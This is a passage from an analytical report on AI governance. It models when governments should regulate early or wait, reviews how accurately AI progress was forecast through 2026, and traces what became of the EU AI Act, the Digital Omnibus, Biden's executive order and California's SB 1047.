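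But the government can also wait to find out whether the danger is real. If it isn't, the government needs no rule and pays nothing. If it is, the government makes the rule late, pays the same 10, and prevents only a share *f* of the loss. The expected cost of waiting is

0.2 × (10 + 100(1 − *f*)).

If a late rule can still prevent 90 per cent of the loss (*f* = 0.9), waiting costs 4 and acting now costs 10. If a late rule can prevent only half, waiting costs 12, so acting now is better. The two cost the same when *f* is 0.6.

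The share *f* varies widely between harms. It is close to 1 for an airline chatbot that invents a refund policy, because the airline can pay the customer. It could be close to 0 for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, if the epidemic is the first sign of the danger. Good tests could raise *f* by revealing the danger before anyone exploits it, so *f* depends on the government's skill and speed as well as on the technology.

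Whether to act early also depends on how likely serious harm is. If the chance were only 5 per cent, the expected loss without any rule would be 5, so an early rule costing 10 wouldn't be worth making, even if no late rule could help.

### When an early rule can't be repealed

So far the early rule has cost 10 whether or not the danger is real. In practice, the cost of an unnecessary rule depends on how soon the legislature repeals it. It could even exceed the cost of a necessary rule, because it might go on blocking products that would have been safe. Call this cost *k*. Acting now then has an expected cost of

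0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × *k*.

| What happens to an unnecessary rule | Its cost (*k*) | Expected cost of acting now | Waiting is better if a late rule prevents more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature repeals it quickly | 5 | 6 | 80% of the loss |
| The legislature repeals it after some years | 10 | 10 | 60% |
| The legislature never repeals it | 20 | 18 | 20% |

Waiting is better when *f* is above 1 − *k*/25. If *k* is 25 or more, acting now is never better than waiting, however little a late rule would prevent.

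Two legislators could therefore agree about the odds and size of the harm and still vote differently. Suppose both think a late rule would prevent half the loss. One votes to act now because she expects the legislature to repeal a mistaken rule within a couple of years, while the other votes to wait because he thinks mistaken rules last forever. If they also disagreed about the odds, they could compare the regret from each choice.

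Much of the disagreement seems to be about these two quantities. Dickinson and Frazier warn about statutes that outlive their purpose, which amounts to claiming that *k* is large. The Centre for Future Generations is in effect claiming that *f* is small and shrinking. Neither side has measured its quantity, and the historical cases differ. Keeping the Audio Home Recording Act seems to have done little harm, but keeping the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably did much more.

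Legislators can lower *k* by giving a rule an expiry date or choosing a duty that costs little to obey. Dickinson and Frazier recommend expiry dates, delayed starts and compulsory reviews for legislators who insist on acting, but doubt that American legislatures have the patience to use them well.

The example also assumes that an early rule works. The Audio Home Recording Act left most digital copying untouched because it regulated the wrong machines. If an early AI rule had a similar flaw and prevented only 40 per cent of the loss, acting now would cost 10 + 0.2 × 60, or 22, compared with 20 for doing nothing, unless the government corrected the rule in time. For some laws, the risk of a badly designed rule may be a better objection to acting early than the difficulty of repeal.

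### Evidence-based AI policy

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if evidence will arrive. In 2025 the question of whether to wait became a debate about "evidence-based AI policy", an idea that almost everyone supports but that people use to argue for opposite policies.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. They note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They want governments to begin with rules that help people find and study AI's risks. Bommasani and colleagues, mostly academic researchers, make similar proposals in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025). They would encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about safety, monitor harms after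 release, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

They also disagree with their opponents about what counts as evidence. Chisholm prefers courts because judges learn from real disputes, and Dickinson and Frazier add that lawsuits bring out facts no legislature could have anticipated. But a court learns about a harm after someone has suffered it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, would also count simulations and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave as evidence. For a danger like engineered disease, that seems clearly right, because the alternative is to wait until people are harmed.

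On the other side, prof serious worries that uncertainty will be used to justify restrictions that prevent the experiments needed to reduce it. This is a fair objection to a ban on research, but a much weaker one to a duty to report findings. The blog's proposal is an observatory with access to data, reports of accidents and near misses, and a direct route to bodies that can quickly restrict a use of AI. Such an observatory would probably need new laws, because companies have little reason to report near misses voluntarily. In practice it would look a lot like Winter and Bullock's radical optionality.

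Adding the chance of missing the danger to the worked example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a late rule can prevent 90 per cent of the loss, but only if officials notice the danger in time, and otherwise the whole 100 is lost. If they have an even chance of noticing, the expected cost of waiting is

0.2 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100) = 12,

which is more than the cost of acting now. Waiting is the better choice only if officials notice in time at least 63 per cent of the time. Someone who wants to wait should therefore be willing to pay for people who look for trouble, and to require companies to tell them about it.

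### Preparing for prevention to fail

A government can also make late action more effective by building resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) puts resilience at the centre of AI policy. Many of its proposals would be useful however AI develops. These include early warning systems, accident reporting, and helping defenders use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

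Mengesha argues that even safeguards that work 99 per cent of the time are unlikely to prevent every failure. For example, if 100 people tried to misuse AI for a serious attack, and safeguards had an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Other dangerous industries learned to respond to accidents by living through them for decades. Mengesha thinks this may not work for AI, because failures could be too severe and leave too little time to react. But governments can borrow some of what those industries built. Nuclear regulators share a standard scale for classifying incidents, so officials in different countries don't have to argue about terms during an emergency. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within set times. An equivalent for AI would need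 a common definition of a serious incident, which is harder to write because AI failures often cross the boundaries between fields such as cybersecurity and biological safety.

Preparation also lowers the cost of waiting. If the benefits office kept twenty trained caseworkers and practised paying claims without its AI agents, it could switch the agents off with far less disruption. In the worked example, suppose such preparations cost 1 and let a late rule prevent 70 per cent of the loss instead of 50 per cent. Waiting then costs 9 in total, including the preparations, which is less than the cost of acting now. The same preparations would limit the damage if the government acted early and its rule failed.

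Some forms of resilience are more controversial, such as competition and the open release of models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour both, partly because a society that relies on a few tightly guarded systems may suffer more when one of them fails. They acknowledge that wide release could make it harder to control a superintelligent AI, if anyone built one. But they think such a system is unlikely to escape control in the way many people fear, and they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to adapt. Someone who expects faster change will trust adaptation less and have more reason to restrict the most dangerous models.

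Society also can't recover from some harms. Mengesha accepts that prevention still offers the best return against threats to humanity's survival, and doesn't treat resilience as a substitute for it. A government could reasonably let courts handle invented refund policies, keep spare caseworkers in the benefits office, and still require that models be tested before release for whether they help with biological weapons.

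## How far ahead AI progress has been foreseen

Anyone who writes a policy for 2031 assumes something about AI in 2031, even if only that it will be like AI today. If AI forecasts are good, a legislature can write rules for the AI that forecasters expect. If the forecasts are poor, it needs rules that work in many possible futures or that change with the technology.

Forecasts of AI can concern its pace (how soon AI can do something), its form (the kind of system that does it, such as a chatbot or an agent) or its effects (what then happens to work, crime or politics). A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the others. For example, someone in 2021 might have guessed correctly when a computer would pass a bar exam, but wrongly expected that a specialised legal program would do it and that law firms would then stop hiring.

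### Recent forecasts of the pace

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Almost everyone had expected slower progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts came closer. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks that what they promised within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

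| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
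| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

FrontierMath consists of very hard maths problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of competitive programming problems. The evaluator METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The time horizon in the table is the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The revenue figures are annualised, meaning that the current rate of sales is scaled up to a full year.

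Todd had expected models to reach 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, but they came close more than three years early. He blames part of the error on how he read the scores. When progress is steady, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20, so anyone who expects the same few points each year will soon forecast too low. He also couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

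Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and many were his own, so they aren't a fair sample of all AI forecasts. But he was more bullish than most forecasters, and he still greatly underestimated the pace of progress in two of his five formal forecasts. The other three fell within his stated ranges.

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked in a survey when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a less pessimistic forecast from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help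 substantially, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

### Forecasts over several years

Most of these forecasts looked less than two years ahead, but a law has to last longer. In 2022 the same institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and other matters. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. It looked at how much probability participants had given to what happened.

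Superforecasters and experts gave low probabilities to AI progress that has since happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that result and three exam-style tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and experts 24.6 per cent. Language models improved faster than expected on all four, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

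The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So the errors on AI didn't come from a general habit of underrating new technology, and a legislature couldn't fix its forecasts by assuming that every technology will arrive sooner than forecasters expect.

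Individual participants also did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat extending the trend either.

However, a forecast that extends a trend depends on which trend is chosen. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. If AI could do five-hour tasks at the start, the two rates would give horizons of about 17 and 33 hours after one year, a difference that a regulator could tolerate. After five years, they would give roughly 2,000 and 59,000 hours, or about one working year and 30 working years.

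Forecasts based on computing power went wrong in a similar way. A comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of two prominent ones, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. They came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but they expected algorithms to become 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by less than 4 and the second by 243. At the second rate, a developer could match a model that needs 10^25 operations today with about 4 × 10^22 five years later, which is below even the level at which the Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose. A legislator who misjudged only the rate of algorithmic progress would therefore still have set a compute threshold that was useless five years later.

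Surveys of AI researchers show the same move towards earlier dates. The median forecast for AI matching people at most or all tasks, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). That review raises the possibility that researchers weren't learning much, since people have long tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 forecast falls in that range, but the 2018 one was more than 40 years out, so researchers seem to have changed their minds.

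### Forecasts that came too early

The most publicised forecasts have a different record. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September, one of the five it could settle had come true, the prediction about the Olympiad medal. The four wrong predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90 per cent of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year.

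Five predictions is a very small sample, and the ledger selected high-profile ones. It counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as a small error, so the two records conflict less than they seem to. Still, three of the four misses were about AI in the workplace, while the one hit was about what AI could do in a test.

Careful forecasters have overshot too. Cotra reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her December 2024 predictions for the end of 2025 were somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. In January 2026 she guessed too low, predicting that by December the best models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. She withdrew the guess within two months, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because a model released in February already managed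 about 12 hours. She now thought 100 hours more likely. The measurement had become very rough by then, and the margin of error on the 12-hour figure ran from 5 to 66 hours.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of progress with the pace their scenario predicted, so an advance that took twelve months instead of six would score 50 per cent. They put the overall pace at about 65 per cent in February and later raised it to 75 per cent.

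Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, objected that the 65 per cent came mainly from test scores and data centre construction. The figure was only 17 per cent for how much AI speeds up people's work, one measure closer to real use. An author of *AI 2027* replied that the leading companies' revenue, another practical measure, had since overtaken the scenario's forecast.

### The revision of November 2026

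In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported little change in its expectations. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident" because their methods had improved. Less than three months later, the group changed its forecast sharply.

The reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks inside the company. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was causing about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

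In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that happening by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

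The forecast can be right only if the speed-up is real. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's best estimate from test scores is 1.9 times the old pace, but that other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR's guess about how much of the speed-up is due to AI is even harder to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

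The speed-up also has to continue. Cotra (2026) explains why this is demanding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to get four to nine times as much done. Ideas then become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

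AI's help therefore has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, and faster still for progress to accelerate. Cotra thinks it may well grow that fast, since each better model speeds up work on the next. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has observed no bottleneck that would prevent this.

The forecast also depends on skill at well-specified tasks carrying over to judgment, such as choosing which experiments to run, and on nobody deliberately slowing development. Lifland and colleagues state the second condition themselves. They are also campaigning for a slowdown, so if governments take the forecast seriously enough, it may never come true.

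The group used several methods, and most pointed to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Many of these methods rely on METR's findings or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The forecast might still be right, but a group that follows AI full-time changed its view by a year or more within three months, and a legislature could hardly have done so that quickly.

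### What forecasters missed in kind

Around 2021, some people foresaw the form AI would take. In August of that year, Stanford researchers coined the term "foundation model" for a single model that developers could adapt to many tasks. The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a scenario for the years to 2026 in which chatbots were popular and models worked together on longer jobs. He also expected AI-driven propaganda to reshape public debate, but its effect has so far been weaker than many people feared.

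Official documents lagged behind. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required chatbots to disclose that they were machines, but it had no rules for models with many uses, even though GPT-3 had been available to developers for nearly a year. A well-informed drafter could have done better in 2021, but would have had to pick the right specialists, who are easy to identify now, from among many who expected something else.

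Reasoning models and agents were harder to plan for because nobody had a good way to measure them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about exam-style tests, which were a sensible choice for the models at the time. METR didn't introduce its time-horizon measure until March 2025, so a law written in 2022 couldn't have used it as a trigger, however good its drafters' forecasts were.

Progress has also been uneven in ways that surprised specialists. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizon was about twenty times as long on easily checked software jobs as on METR's tests, when its author had expected it to be four times as long. Todd made the opposite mistake in mathematics. He thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new, but it turned out to be narrow.

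### Why social change may be slower

Forecasters have been more accurate about AI's economic effects, which most of them expected to be small in the near term. Todd agreed that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't.

The adoption figures help explain why. If AI cuts the time for a task by a third and people use it for 5.7 per cent of their work, they save 1.9 per cent of their time. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that is well under 1 per cent a year, which is hard to pick out from everything else that affects productivity. The institute's panel expects AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, according to Aigazine, a site for AI news. At the same saving per task, people would then save 6 per cent of their time, enough for economists to notice but not enough to transform an economy.

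Most organisations can't make full use of a new tool until they change how they work. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s but saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors. Similarly, a hospital or bank that wants to rely on AI agents has to decide who checks their work and who pays for mistakes. Largely for this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect it to take decades to spread through the economy.

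AI, however, needs no new buildings, and customers are buying it faster than forecasters expected. Agents might also do some of the reorganising. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict what would happen to society if AI research sped up. METR ran the survey because people disagreed so much about whether faster research would transform the economy or make little difference outside the laboratories.

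The case for expecting AI to affect jobs and output slowly over the next few years seems fairly strong. But it has little bearing on harms that don't depend on wide adoption. A model can help one person attack a power grid even while the average office worker still uses AI for a few emails a day.

### What this means for writing policy

Since 2022, most forecasters have expected AI abilities to arrive later than they did, so governments should set triggers earlier than the forecasts suggest. If experts expect a dangerous ability in 2030 and a licensing office takes 18 months to set up, a government that trusts the forecast would start in mid-2028. But if the forecast is off by as much as Todd's was on FrontierMath, the ability would arrive in early 2027, and the government should have started in 2025. A trigger tied to measured ability partly avoids this problem, because it takes effect sooner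 if progress is faster.

But people can fail to notice that a trigger has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Cotra read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already met it. If a company with all the data can be months late or unsure, a regulator with less data needs a trigger set well below the point of danger.

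Assuming that everything will arrive earlier than forecast would also be a mistake. Predictions about AI at work have often been premature, and a government that retrained millions of office workers in 2023 for jobs that hadn't changed would have wasted a lot of money. When forecasts can be wrong in either direction, a policy that holds up in both cases is a better choice than one that relies on an adjusted forecast.

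In an article for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, Nicklas Berild Lundblad of Google DeepMind compares AI news to weather and the long-term shift to climate. He wants lawmakers to ignore the news and prepare for several possible long-term outcomes, described by measures such as the share of jobs displaced and the length of the tasks AI can do alone. This is good advice for most effects on society. But he assumes that governments have time to prepare, which now looks doubtful when it comes to the pace of AI research.

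A review every five years is too slow if AI is automating research. If progress is twice as fast as before, five years will bring what used to take ten, even without further acceleration. The first full review of the AI Act is due in August 2029. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI will have taken over AI research about two years before then. Even if that forecast is two years too early, the takeover will happen at about the time the reviewers start work. Rules about AI capabilities therefore need a review at least once a year, and a way to act between reviews. Rules about AI's effects on employment can probably keep the longer cycle, provided someone monitors adoption figures between reviews.

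### What would make forecasts good enough to plan on

Forecasts can help a government choose a policy without giving an exact date. In the earlier worked example, a reporting duty was the best policy whenever the chance of fast progress was between about 7 and 52 per cent, so forecasters only had to show whether the chance was below, within or above that range. A government could trust them to do this if their current forecasts for 2029 to 2031 proved more accurate than extending a simple trend, and if about 80 per cent of outcomes fell within their 80 per cent ranges. The forecasts would also have to be about things that a law can use, such as how long agents can work alone or how many developers a compute threshold covers.

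Forecasts would be a weaker basis for planning if they repeatedly missed in the same direction, though unpredictable misses would be worse, because a government can correct for a steady bias. The same would be true if predicted dates moved by several years within a few months, even if the latest date proved right. More questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030, including ones on computer research spending and the share of people in work. These will test forecasts made eight years ahead.

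Accurate forecasts over a year or two wouldn't show that someone can also forecast further ahead. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who did best on short-term questions had no consistent view of the long-term risks, so their accuracy gave little guidance about whose long-term forecasts to believe.

AI may improve forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, which had been clearly behind a year earlier. But most questions in such contests are about whether an event will happen, while a legislator needs to know what will happen if a law passes and what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists such conditional questions among the remaining challenges. They are also much harder to score, because only one of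 the two outcomes can be observed.

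## What became of AI rules written since 2021

A rule can age because the technology changes, because politics changes, or because public bodies lack the capacity to apply it. A drafter in 2021 with a perfect forecast of AI technology would still not have known that European standards bodies would miss two deadlines, or that an American president would revoke his predecessor's order on AI. The AI rules of 2021 to 2026 offer some evidence on which of the three causes matters most, because very different governments were responding to the same rapid progress.

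### The AI Act before ChatGPT

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, published in April 2021, based a company's duties on the intended purpose of its AI system. EU product law already worked this way for things like toys and medical devices. The strictest duties would apply to AI that keeps products safe and to a list of sensitive uses, such as choosing between job applicants. The Commission called the framework "future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices".

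To allow for changes in technology, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have let the Commission update an annex of techniques that counted as AI and add uses to the high-risk list within certain areas. Neither power would have helped much with ChatGPT. It was built with machine learning, which the annex already included, and it had no particular use to add to the list.

EU officials noticed general-purpose AI well before ChatGPT, but at first they decided to leave it out of the AI Act. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, proposed treating such systems as having no intended purpose. Under the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), selling or using one "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. This followed from the law's design, which tied duties to a system's intended purpose. A company that turned a general-purpose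 system into a hiring tool would have taken on the duties itself.

A year later the national governments had moved some way towards regulating these systems. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) would have applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI that companies might build into high-risk systems. The Commission would first have had to consult, assess the impact and write further rules on how the duties would apply. Ministers adopted this position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Governments had been negotiating the text for months, so ChatGPT's release can't be why they dropped the full exemption. Some of those involved had evidently foreseen the problem but planned to solve it later.

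### The chapter on general-purpose models

ChatGPT had more influence on the European Parliament. In June 2023 its members voted by 499 to 28 for a version of the AI Act with new duties for foundation models and generative AI, according to K&L Gates' *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Developers of foundation models would have had to assess risks, check their training data and limit energy use, regardless of how customers used the models.

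In December 2023 Parliament and the Council agreed on a compromise that kept the original scheme for AI systems and added a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models that pose systemic risk. They chose a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify those models.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were making. Training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros. Pagallo's *LLMs meet the AI Act* (2025) reports that GPT-4 took about 10^25 operations to train, so the EU's threshold was close to the best-known model of the time. The Commission wrote that it might update the figure so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". This suggests that the threshold should rise as AI improves, although the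 Act itself is less clear.

Pagallo, an Italian legal scholar, thinks the new chapter made the AI Act more fragile. The 2021 proposal promised a single future-proof definition of AI, but the final Act has five related definitions, and the drafters dropped their references to technological neutrality. He compares the Act with the EU's 2000 law on electronic money, which PayPal and similar services soon made obsolete and the EU replaced in 2009. He fears that the AI Act will also need revising too often.

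The EU amended the Act within two years of its entry into force, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the chapter on general-purpose AI. Without that chapter, the law would have been in worse trouble. If legislators had finished in mid-2022 with something like the Slovenian text, the EU's new AI law would have exempted the most important AI product of the decade. They avoided this largely because they were slow, which was more luck than planning, but people who favour waiting can fairly cite it as an example.

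### A code in place of standards

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages. Its bans applied from February 2025 and the chapter on general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the rest was due in August 2026.

The Act provided for a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models apply the new chapter, because formal technical standards would have taken years. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups. It was due by May 2025 and came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began. The Commission then published guidelines for models with systemic risk. Developers of these models have to evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*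 (2025).

The code is voluntary, and a company that follows it doesn't get the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a formal standard. But the experts finished it in about ten months, while the Commission had not requested standards for these models by October 2026. Because the technology changes so fast, having a weaker code now is probably more useful than waiting for a stronger standard.

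The compute threshold was soon challenged too. In July 2025 France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise it to ease the burden on European developers, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In October the Commission's research centre published six reports on how to regulate such models, including one on training compute (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). Because the Commission had its own research to draw on, its failure to update the threshold by July 2026 looks more like hesitation over a disputed choice than a lack of capacity.

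### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's rules for high-risk AI depend heavily on technical standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, when the others were still unfinished.

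In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* of 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Parliament and the Council hoped to agree by late April 2026 but first had to settle a dispute over products that already have their own safety laws. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

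The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives a reason for each main change:

| Change | Stated reason | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later start for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Late standards and national authorities | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Later start for high-risk AI in regulated products | Late standards and national authorities | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
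| More time to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Time to adapt without disrupting the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | Technological and social developments | None | 2 December 2026 |

The law also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it is sufficient. The stated reason was the burden on small companies. AI in machinery moved to the separate law on machine safety to avoid overlapping rules. The AI Office gained wider powers over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the text calls on the Commission to give the office enough permanent expert staff.

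The delay in standards looks like a capacity problem, but technology may have contributed. The Commission requested the standards while legislators were still rewriting the Act, partly in response to ChatGPT. A test of accuracy is also harder to write for a system that does many things than for one that does a single job. The first standard to come out concerns how a company is run, which changes more slowly than AI does, but one standard is only weak evidence that technology contributed to the delay.

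Technology is harder to blame for countries' delays in setting up national authorities, because a government can choose an authority and hire its staff without knowing what next year's models will do. The staff needed is also small. In 2021 the Commission estimated that each country would need between 1 and 25 full-time staff to supervise the Act, which is at most 675 people across 27 countries.

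The new ban is the package's clearest response to technology, because apps that undress people in photographs had become common since 2024. It is also better drafted than the original scheme, because it covers both systems meant for making such images and systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them when the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A company therefore can't avoid the ban by saying its image generator is intended for art.

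Elsewhere the legislators relied more on intended purpose. Under the amended rules, AI in a product counts as a safety component only if its provider intended it to prevent or reduce a danger. The legislators therefore avoided the Act's main weakness for one type of harm but left it in place for others.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She is right that most of those demands survive, but the new ban is a real change. If the standards arrive by late 2027, the delay may prove to have been reasonable.

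### The American executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the models against theft, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

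The order's main threshold, 10^26 operations, was about ten times the compute used to train GPT-4, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. If the compute in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, ordinary leading models would pass this threshold about a year and a half after passing the EU's, which is a tenth as high.

The order also provided well for its own revision. The numbers applied only until the Commerce Department set its own, which the department then had to keep up to date. None of this could stop a new president from revoking the order, and President Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Another order three days later described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation.

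The technology had probably not made the order obsolete by the time it was revoked. The Republican Party had promised to repeal it in its July 2024 platform, when few models, if any, had reached its compute threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which led many people to question compute thresholds, on the day of the revocation.

### California's SB 1047 and DeepSeek

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train. The cost threshold excluded start-ups and universities. Developers who modified a covered model had duties only if their work exceeded a lower set of limits, including a cost of $10 million.

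Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. Several large technology companies and investors had campaigned against it.

People sometimes say that DeepSeek made SB 1047 obsolete within months. That could be true of the bill's design, but DeepSeek can't have caused the veto, because it released V3, the model on which it built R1, only afterwards, in December 2024.

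DeepSeek reported that training V3 on its own chips took 2.788 million chip-hours, which it estimated would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Critics objected that this left out earlier research and failed experiments. Those costs matter for judging DeepSeek's total spending, but SB 1047 counted only the computing used to train the model, at market rental prices. The $5.6 million is therefore close to the figure that would have applied under SB 1047, and about an eighteenth of the bill's limit.

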